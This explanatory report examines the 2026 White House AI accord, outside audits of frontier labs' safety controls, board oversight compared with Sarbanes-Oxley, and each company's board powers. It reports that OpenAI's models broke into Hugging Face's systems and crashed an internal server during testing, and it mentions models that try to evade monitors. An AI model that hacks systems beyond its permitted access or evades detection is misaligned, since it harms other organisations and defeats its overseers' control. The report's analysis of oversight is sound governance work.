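# Outside audits of safety controls at frontier AI companies

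## What did the AI companies promise in the 2026 White House accord?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary commitment on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump and executives of six US technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers "internal controls, audits and board oversight". Each company promised to put controls on its frontier models, have an internal team and then an outside party check those controls, and send the resulting reports to an independent committee of its board. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a company that trains them is a frontier AI company.

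In the accord's title, "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. On the day of the signing, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The title can mislead because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a machine that far exceeds human beings at almost every mental task.

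In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during internal testing. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed further incidents. It also cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

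### Controls, evaluations and audits

One example can illustrate three terms that recur in discussions of the accord. Suppose a company is testing a model that writes and runs software. The tests take place on a closed network, and the model should not be able to reach the internet. The company installs a filter that blocks outgoing connections and an alarm that alerts an engineer whenever the model attempts one. It also has a rule that the engineer must stop the test when the alarm goes off.

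The filter, the alarm and the rule are internal controls, meaning procedures or technical measures that a company uses to prevent, detect or correct failures. Here the filter prevents safety failures, the alarm detects them and the rule corrects them.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Staff might give the model a task that it could finish faster with internet access, then count how often it tries to get that access and how often it succeeds. Running the test with the filter on measures the model and the filter together, which is often more useful than measuring the model alone with the filter off.

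An audit is an examination of a company's claims, controls or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Suppose a company claims that its filter was running during every test in the past three months. An auditor would use that claim as the criterion, ask for the full list of tests, draw a sample, check the logs to see whether the filter was on, and find out what the engineer did after each alarm. The conclusion might be that the filter was off in three of forty sampled tests. A reader learns from this whether the company does what it claims to do, but learns little about how dangerous the model is, because a harmless model can have a broken filter and a very capable model can have a sound one.

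The company's own staff can do both kinds of work. They know the system best, but they answer to managers who want the model released, and some may have built the filter. Outsiders don't answer to those managers, but they see only what the company lets them see. "Outside assessor" means anyone from outside the company who examines its models or practices, whether or not the work amounts to an audit. The distinction matters here because the accord allows for both an auditor and an evaluator.

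### The four layers

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. The accord begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four "layers of controls and audits".

Under the accord's operating controls, each company is to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Alignment here means the degree to which a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This second duty is stricter because it requires an outcome. On a literal reading, a single break-in would breach it, whereas a company can meet the monitoring duty by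 watching closely, whatever it finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* connects the hacking clause to the way companies now link frontier models to software tools and computer environments, which lets the models act on other systems as well as produce text. The clause also covers training, which matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while a customer was using them.

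The company is also to "empower" an internal team to make sure that "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. In the example, a second group of employees would confirm that the filter was on and that somebody read the alarms. The accord does not explicitly require the checkers to be different people from the engineers who run the filter. However, its clause on the board committee lists "the teams operating the controls" separately from "internal and external auditors", so separation is the natural reading. It is harder to tell how much power "empower" implies, which could range from only writing memos to stopping a training run.

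Each company is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. According to Business Standard, this outside check is valuable because developers of frontier models currently do much of the safety testing of their own products.

The wording limits what this layer guarantees in two ways. First, "auditor or evaluator" covers people who do different jobs. A specialist who spends a week trying to get a model past the filter is an evaluator, and may never look at three months of logs. Second, "as intended" refers, on its face, to the company's own intentions. If the company designed its filter to block only a short list of known dangerous addresses, and the filter blocks exactly those, it works as intended. The clause does not plainly require anyone outside the company to judge whether the short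 list is good enough.

A committee of the board of directors, the body that oversees a company's management on behalf of its owners, is at the top. The committee is independent if its members are not managers and have no disqualifying ties to the company. It is to oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external checkers, and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". The finding about three tests out of forty would reach people who neither built the filter nor depend on the model's release date for their jobs. Business Standard describes the aim as keeping AI safety from remaining a purely technical matter inside an engineering organisation.

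The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors common criteria. This carries a legal risk, because competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may violate antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

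### Who signed, and what kind of promise it is

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names the six executives who signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI, but both names refer to the same signatory, since SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026.

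Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives of the data-analysis company Palantir were present but did not sign the accord. Its preamble nevertheless refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Crowell & Moring note that few companies train such models while many deploy them, and that it is not yet clear whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

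No court can enforce the document. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding." Zuckerberg presented it as a start. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump himself had spoken of "self-policing".

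Before the accord, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar set of companies in July and September 2023, and in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring see the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Every checker in the accord either works for the company or has an arrangement with it, whereas the June scheme used government examiners.

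The signatories left room for legislation, writing that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They also committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone required them. Crowell & Moring stress the words "over time" in the passage on codification and conclude that the accord does not support immediate legislation. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California passed laws in the autumn of 2026 on validating AI auditors.

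### What the text leaves open

The accord omits nearly everything that separates a rigorous audit from a formality. It is a one-page statement of principle, too short to set out an audit regime, and was probably all that six rival companies could sign on the same afternoon.

- Who qualifies as an auditor. The text asks for independence and does not define it. It mentions no licence, training or experience. An accounting firm, a security consultancy and a small research group could all take the role.
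- Who chooses the auditor and who pays. The accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government, as Business Standard notes. That leaves the choice, and presumably the bill, with the company under examination. Whether its managers or its board committee would do the choosing is also open.
- Against which criteria. There is no prescribed testing method and no list of controls that every company must have. Two auditors could examine identical filters at two companies and reach opposite conclusions, because one company had promised to block every connection and the other only suspicious ones.
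- What the auditor may see. No clause grants access to logs, staff, unreleased models or records of past incidents.
- How often. An auditor who finds the filter working in January knows nothing about a new version that engineers install in February. The accord sets no interval and does not tie an audit to the release of a new model.
- What becomes public. The reports go to the board committee. Neither the government nor customers nor the other signatories have a right to read them, or even to learn that an auditor has delivered one.
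- What follows a bad finding. The committee must see to it that the company fixes the problem. The preamble asks that companies resolve issues "promptly", but there is no deadline, no duty to pause training or hold back a release in the meantime, and no penalty.

The last gap is the hardest to fill through goodwill alone. A company could learn in March that its filter had been off in three of forty tests, schedule the repair for the summer, keep testing, and still comply with the letter of the accord.

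### The milestones of December 2026

The accord also set no dates. Some came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials whose creation Trump announced on 4 October 2026 and which the press mostly calls the AI task force. Crowell & Moring list its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The task force was assigned to coordinate federal policy and to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that it had formally adopted its charter. At the signing, Trump had also talked of a separate ten-member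 committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name members or explain how it would operate.

On 3 December 2026, members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which reported official deadlines for "four central goals" and said the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". CNA (2026) carried a wire report with the fullest account of the White House statement. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds an item on roadmaps.

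| Due date | What the companies agreed to do | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | CNA |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for implementing internal controls, including controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" | CNA |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | The News International |
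| 31 January 2027 | Have in place "minimum internal standards for internal controls" | CNA |
| 31 January 2027 | "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | CNA |

The dates make the promise easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. The word "hire" also settles one of the open questions, at least in practice, because it means the companies will engage their auditors themselves.

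The wording also changed in other ways. In September, the outsider was to assess whether the controls work. In December, the auditor was to "monitor model safety", which could mean the larger job of continuously watching the models themselves, or could just be loose drafting. The December wording also omits the option of an "evaluator". The companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting of the board committee. This is the weakest of the commitments, although convening a few directors would seem the easiest to carry out.

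The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. A company may therefore hire someone to check its controls before it has settled what those controls must achieve. This may help, since an auditor who arrives early can object to a weak standard while it is still a draft. But a board committee that meets by the end of January will have had an auditor for perhaps four weeks, and its first review of compliance will probably rest mainly on reports from management and the internal team.

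As of 4 December 2026, none of these accounts of the meeting named an auditor hired by a company or a committee set up by a board. The internal team is probably the closest to completion, because many AI developers already had internal safety teams before the accord, as Crowell & Moring observe. No reported milestone requires a company to publish its auditor's name, the terms of the engagement or the findings.

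## Why should auditors report to a board committee rather than to management?

Under the top layer of the accord, the outside auditor reports to independent directors, on the theory that managers have more reason than directors to play down a bad finding. In a US company, the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the managers below run nearly everything else, which at a frontier AI company includes the safety controls and the release dates. An auditor who reports to management therefore reports to the people whose work the audit examines.

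### The accountability argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Managers run the controls. A finding that a control failed is also a finding that some manager did a poor job.
2. Managers gain from a fast release. As The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, a company may have "enormous financial incentives" to deploy a model quickly even when testing has turned up unresolved risks.
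3. Managers decide most of what the board hears. Directors meet several times a year and read papers that managers prepare, so a problem that managers leave out may never reach them.
4. Managers can put pressure on an auditor who answers to them. They can narrow what the auditor examines, ask for softer wording, or hire someone else next time.
5. If the auditor reports straight to directors, managers can no longer decide whether the directors learn of the problem. The directors can then do something about it.

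A manager who sincerely thinks a lapse was trivial will leave it out of the board papers, just as a dishonest manager would.

There is already some evidence for the fourth step in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of outside assessments that use non-public information. They add that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl uses the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash to show what happens when a client can replace a strict examiner. Banks paid these agencies to grade packages of loans, and if an analyst refused a package the top grade, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. Rating a loan isn't the same as auditing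 a control, but a client who is free to switch puts the same pressure on the examiner. Scholl uses the example to argue against private AI auditing in general. The same problem limits what a board committee can achieve, because letting directors choose the auditor only helps if they choose on different grounds from the managers.

The argument also holds only if the directors are independent of management, understand the auditors' report, and can make management fix the problems found.

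Reporting to a board committee protects an audit from managers' personal interest in hiding a failure, but not from the company's commercial interest. Even a director with no ties to the chief executive has a duty to the company and its shareholders, who may gain as much from an early release as the managers do.

The case for reporting to a board committee assumes that directors can judge the findings, which is harder for some findings than for others. Any director can follow a report that a network filter was off during three tests. A report that a monitoring system caught 80 percent of a model's simulated attempts to break out is much harder to judge, because the figure may not hold for a model that tries to avoid detection. Directors who can't judge the figure themselves will probably ask the managers what it means, which gives the managers back much of the influence they lost when auditors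 began reporting to the committee.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that overseers need the power to make decisions that bind the company, and funding that the company can't withdraw when it dislikes a decision. Yoshino and Lemos both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to provide independent oversight of its platforms, so they are recommending their own model. A committee of directors has one advantage over a body like this, because the board already has legal authority over managers. But the committee generally has only the powers that the full board gives it, and the full board can take them back.

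Managers can still take part in an audit that reports to directors. The auditor needs engineers to explain the system, and an engineer may know of a second safeguard that made a lapse harmless. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the company a structured chance to correct factual errors while protecting the conclusions from its influence. They also recommend giving the full, unredacted report to both executives and the board, and a summary or redacted version to the public.

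### The model in US corporate law

The accord's structure resembles the one US companies have used for auditing their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed the act after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Section 301 governs whom the auditor answers to, and section 404 requires a check on the company's internal controls.

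Under section 301, the audit committee of a listed company's board is directly responsible for appointing the outside auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work, including settling disagreements between the auditor and managers about financial reporting. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, and the committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. The committee must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. Stock exchanges may not list a company that fails to comply.

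Section 404 requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and to publish their conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must then give its own opinion. For example, if a company requires two people to approve every payment above a certain sum, the auditor would check a sample of those payments for both approvals.

The most serious defect is a material weakness, which leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant misstatement will go unnoticed. Managers cannot report that the controls are effective if even one material weakness exists at the end of the year. The weakness counts even if every payment turns out to be honest, because the test is what could have happened. By the same logic, a network filter that was off would count as a defect even if the model never tried to connect.

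Here is how these powers compare with the accord and the milestones of December 2026:

| Matter | Sarbanes-Oxley | The accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing the auditor | The audit committee does it | No rule; under the December milestones, companies "hire" the auditor |
| Paying the auditor | The committee sets the fee and the company must fund it | No rule |
| Overseeing the auditor | The committee does it, and settles disputes with managers | The committee is to "oversee and receive reports"; no rule on disputes |
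| Who may sit on the committee | Directors who take no other fees from the company and are not affiliated with it | "Independent" directors, with no definition |
| Expertise | The company must disclose whether the committee has a financial expert (section 407) | No rule |
| Reports from inside the company | Managers publish a yearly assessment; employees can complain anonymously | Operating teams and internal auditors report to the committee |
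| The auditor's conclusion | The company publishes it in the annual report | It goes to the committee |
| Repairing defects | Section 404 requires disclosure and sets no repair deadline | The committee is to "ensure" repair, with no deadline |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | Delisting or action by the securities regulator | None |

The most important gap is over who appoints the auditor, because it can undo the separate reporting line. An auditor who sends every report to the committee but depends on the chief executive for next year's contract still has a reason to please the chief executive. In the December milestones that CNA reported, the deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the target date for the committee's meeting. If a company follows this order, its managers may choose the auditor before the committee meets. The company could easily fix this by having the committee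 approve the contract or rerun the selection, and nothing in the accord prevents it from doing so.

The accord goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley in two ways. It explicitly makes the committee responsible for seeing that the company fixes whatever the auditor finds. It also has the operating teams report to the committee, which gives directors a second account to compare with the auditor's. If the team that runs the filter reports that it was on all quarter and the auditor reports otherwise, the directors can ask about the discrepancy. How useful the second account is depends on how freely the team can write it, since its members still answer to managers for their pay and promotion.

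### One bad finding on two routes

In the earlier example, an auditor found the network filter off in three of forty sampled tests. Suppose an engineer had switched it off to finish a run on time, and in one of those three tests the model reached a server outside the company. The company plans to release the model in ten days.

If the auditor reports to managers, it might never make the finding, because the manager who signs the contract can limit the audit to models already on sale, which would exclude this one. If the auditor does find the three failed tests, the manager can read the draft, argue that the server was harmless, and have "control failure" changed to "opportunity for improvement". The chief executive then decides what to tell the board, and might present a slide showing that the filter worked in 37 of 40 tests, or 92.5 percent, which is true but omits the server. Managers also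 decide when to repair the filter, and may delay the repair until after the release. If the auditor objects to any of this, managers can hire a different one next year.

Now suppose the committee hired the auditor and its chair approves the scope. The sample includes the unreleased model. Managers see the draft and can correct factual errors, but the auditor sends the final report to the directors and then meets them without managers present. The directors learn about the server before the release. They can ask the engineers for an explanation, order a repair and a new sample, and ask the full board to delay the release until the results are in.

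The finding can stop on this route too:

- The company supplies the list of tests from which the auditor draws the sample. If the three tests aren't on the list, the auditor won't find them.
- The directors may not see why one connection matters, and accept the managers' view that it doesn't.
- They may understand the finding perfectly well and decide that a delay would cost too much.
- The committee may ask for a delay and the full board may refuse.

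People who didn't run the filter now know about the failure, and there is a record that they knew. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, can hold directors liable for consciously ignoring serious warning signs, so a written report also gives directors a reason of their own to act.

Financial auditing has two further safeguards. A listed company must disclose a material weakness that is still open at the end of its financial year, even if no director wants to. If it dismisses its auditor, it must announce this within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor, which makes it harder to replace a strict auditor quietly. Under the accord, a finding that the committee decides to ignore is not reported beyond the committee.

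### What researchers found about the financial version

In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had acknowledged the weakness while the accounts were still wrong, and the share fell over time. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for work other than auditing.

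The sample makes the system look worse than it is because it leaves out companies that found and repaired a weakness before anything went wrong in their accounts. Weak controls are also easier to identify once an error has come to light. Still, most of the weaknesses went unreported, even though these companies had managers' assessments and many had an outside auditor and an audit committee with the powers of section 301. The study can't fully separate weaknesses that nobody noticed from those that somebody noticed but did not report.

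*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), a follow-up by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, suggests why people might leave weak controls out of their reports. After a company corrected its accounts, lawsuits and departures of managers and auditors were more common if it had earlier reported its weak controls than if it had not. The comparison doesn't prove that the reporting caused these outcomes, but it offers little reassurance to a manager or auditor deciding whether to report a weakness. An AI company could face the same problem if a plaintiff obtained a committee's records after an accident, since a report that warned of the failure would be more damaging than one that missed it.

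Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) estimates the costs of compliance by comparing companies on either side of a size cutoff. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying with Section 404. Those just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise similar, so differences between them probably come from the law. Iliev found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees, made reported earnings more cautious, and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. The fees would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computing, but the time of senior people might matter more. In The National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, two advisers to company boards say that this work "eats up audit committee meetings", and that audits of controls at larger companies are detailed.

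A later paper, *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, 2017), studied small companies whose managers assess the controls but which don't need an auditor's opinion. It estimated that these companies together saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost about $719 million in earnings because weaknesses went unrepaired. The second figure is less certain, because it depends on inferring which companies had weaknesses that they didn't report. If it is roughly right, the outside opinion would have been worth more than it cost even at small companies, and the accord's addition of an outside check to the internal one was justified.

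All of these studies concern section 404. Section 301 is closer to the question of who the auditor should answer to, but the evidence on it comes largely from interviews. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors described audit committees as more active and knowledgeable than before the act, but many said that managers remained a driving force in appointing and dismissing auditors, even though the law gives this power to the committee.

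Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports similar findings from more recent interviews. In 2025, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors, interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs. Ninety percent had discussed the most difficult judgments in the audit with their auditors, often every quarter. The chairs valued contact outside formal meetings and having the auditor attend executive sessions, the part of a meeting usually held without managers. But informal talks with managers still played a "meaningful role" in how the chairs judged an auditor's quality and independence. The chairs had some reason to present themselves well to a regulator, so managers may have more influence than they reported.

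John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the act in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence that the act caused this was weak. The costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, though they came down over time. It remained unclear whether the act did more good than harm, partly because it applied to almost all listed companies at about the same time, which left researchers few comparable companies without it.

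### What carries over to AI

Managers at an AI company have almost the same conflict of interest as managers elsewhere. They run the safety controls and gain from fast releases, much as other managers keep the accounts and gain from good earnings. Some of the same practical remedies are available and cost little. An AI company's committee can sign the auditor's contract, meet the auditor without managers and give employees an anonymous way to reach the committee. An anonymous channel may be especially useful in the example above, because an engineer who knows that someone left three tests off the list could tell the directors. According to Mondaq, the audit committees and auditors the PCAOB interviewed treated whistleblower programmes and hotlines as a key way to detect fraud.

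Other parts of the financial model fit AI less well. Financial auditors apply the same accounting rules at every company, and most use the same published framework for judging controls. AI safety controls have no such standard, so a committee will find it harder to tell a serious defect from a minor one, and managers can more easily argue that a defect is minor.

AI systems also change faster than accounts do. A Section 404 review covers whether controls were effective at the end of the financial year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend fresh reviews after major events such as new releases and serious incidents. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes a related problem at companies that use AI, where a tool approved for summarizing documents may later rank or screen them even though its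 approval papers stay accurate. She recommends that boards check periodically whether a system still does what it did when they approved it. A committee at a frontier AI company that meets four times a year would need a rule requiring the auditor to report between meetings, at least before each major release.

The people harmed also differ. False accounts mainly harm investors, whose interests directors already have a duty to protect. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company. Directors have a financial reason to prevent such harm only to the extent that it also hurts their own company, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. This difference weakens the case for relying on directors more than the others do, because it applies even to a committee that is fully independent of management and fully understands the auditors' report.

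Finally, it will be harder to find out whether the arrangement works for AI than for financial reporting. Rice and Weber could count missed weaknesses because companies must correct false accounts in public. To repeat their test, a researcher would need to know which safety incidents had happened and what each auditor had told the committee beforehand about the failed control. The accord doesn't require companies to publish either.

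## Can the boards of these six companies act on a bad report?

Directors at all six companies have the legal power to order a repair, block a release or stop a training run if they learn that a safety control is broken. The companies differ in how much of that power a committee holds and in who can replace the directors for using it.

Of the six companies, only OpenAI appears to have a public document that lets a board committee halt a release. At Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX, one or two founders hold most of the shareholder votes. The table is current as of early December 2026, and older figures are marked with their dates.

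| Company | State of incorporation | Who controls the votes | Board body for AI safety | Can that body stop a release or a training run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board: Zico Kolter (chair); in 2024 also Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Release: yes. Training: not public |
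| Anthropic | Delaware | Seven founders have 50.1% on general matters; a trust elects four of seven directors | No committee announced | Trust: no, it can only replace directors. Committee: not public |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, slightly more than half (2025) | No committee announced for the accord | Not public |
| Meta | Delaware (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% (2025) | No committee announced for the accord | Not public |
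| Nvidia | Delaware | Nobody; Jensen Huang owns less than 4% (2025) | No committee announced for model safety | Not public |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Texas | Elon Musk, close to 80% before the company's stock market listing in June 2026 | No committee announced | Not public |

At companies that haven't announced a safety committee, some directors may still deal with AI safety, since audit committees often review major risks. But outsiders can't tell who would receive the auditor's report or what the recipients could do with it.

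### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if the nonprofit kept certain powers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the conditions that matter most for a bad audit report:

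- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. A contract with the business gives it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the model's risk falls below the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework.
- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
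- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the board of the business. He may attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees, and he receives the information that its directors receive.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. A court in San Francisco settles disputes over the memorandum.

Delaware News (2025) lists matching conditions on the committee's powers and its chair. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

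The mission-only rule is meant to keep shareholders' interest in an early release out of these decisions. After a finding like the one about the network filter, directors at most companies could weigh the repair against the cost of a delay. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider that cost, although it would be hard for anyone who wasn't at the meeting to show that they had.

The memorandum does not mention halting a training run. This is a serious gap, because there was no release to halt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The committee oversees "model development", and its approval right might cover the start of a risky run, but that depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security" in these provisions.

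The committee is also less separate from the business than its place in the nonprofit suggests. When OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024, the other members besides Kolter were D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Any other director on the committee was therefore reviewing a company they helped to run. The memorandum set a deadline of late October 2026 for adding a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had not named one a month before the deadline.

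Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since offered some evidence, in testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without pushback, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, found no public details of when or why the committee used its power. The testimony carries some weight because Kolter gave it in court, but delays that managers accept without complaint are a weak test of the committee's power.

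### What the board did in the 2026 pauses

The Hugging Face break-in was a harder test, and the committee's role in the preceding events is unknown. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The company took about a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible.

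Either nobody told the committee about the earlier escapes, so it could not use its power to intervene, or the directors knew and let the testing continue. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain questions whether it has the capacity, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. An outside auditor could supply some of the missing information, provided the committee learns of a failure while the tests are still running.

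In August OpenAI paused some training and evaluation work because its next model, Astra, was approaching the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The published accounts attribute both decisions to the company, so it is unclear whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's decision in September not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Jain did not mention any director or committee. Managers may have acted alone, or they may have expected the committee to refuse. Either way, they held the model back themselves, so the episode is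 little evidence of what directors would do if managers disputed a bad report.

### When directors and the chief executive disagree

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board had full legal authority to do so, and no shareholder could outvote it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

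The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors gave the public almost no evidence for their decision, which made it much easier to oppose. If an outside auditor had reported to the board then, the directors would have had a second account of the safety processes to show to employees and investors.

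Nvidia's board also reversed itself, in November 2026. The company has no controlling shareholder, and according to Outlook India's *After Jensen Huang's Exit, Who Holds The Reins At Nvidia?*, all of its directors except Huang counted as independent and a majority could remove any officer without cause. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. *Nvidia's Huang Ousted by Board in Move That Roils AI Economy* (King, 2026) described his departure as a removal by the board. *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026) reported that the board refused on 17 November to take him back. Six days later Nvidia announced that the directors had voted unanimously to reinstate him. It said they were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior government officials, confident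 that his return posed no risk to national security.

The directors may have learned something reassuring, and the case did not concern the behaviour of AI models, but it gives some idea of how a board can respond to a serious allegation. Nvidia's directors formed a committee of independent members, which hired its own lawyers, and they kept its investigation going after Huang returned. They also created a committee on national security and export control. IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* names its members as Suzanne Nora Johnson, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri, and notes a report that no Nvidia director had national security experience.

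The board also planned to hire a chief compliance officer. Under the plan announced on 23 November, the officer would report to a board committee. A week later, according to IBTimes UK, the company said the officer would report to the chief executive and the board. If the later description is exact, the plan changed so that the person who checks the company's compliance would also report to its chief executive.

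### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Anthropic says this legal form lets directors balance public interests against profit but leaves them directly accountable only to stockholders. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the special class of shares that gives the trust its power.

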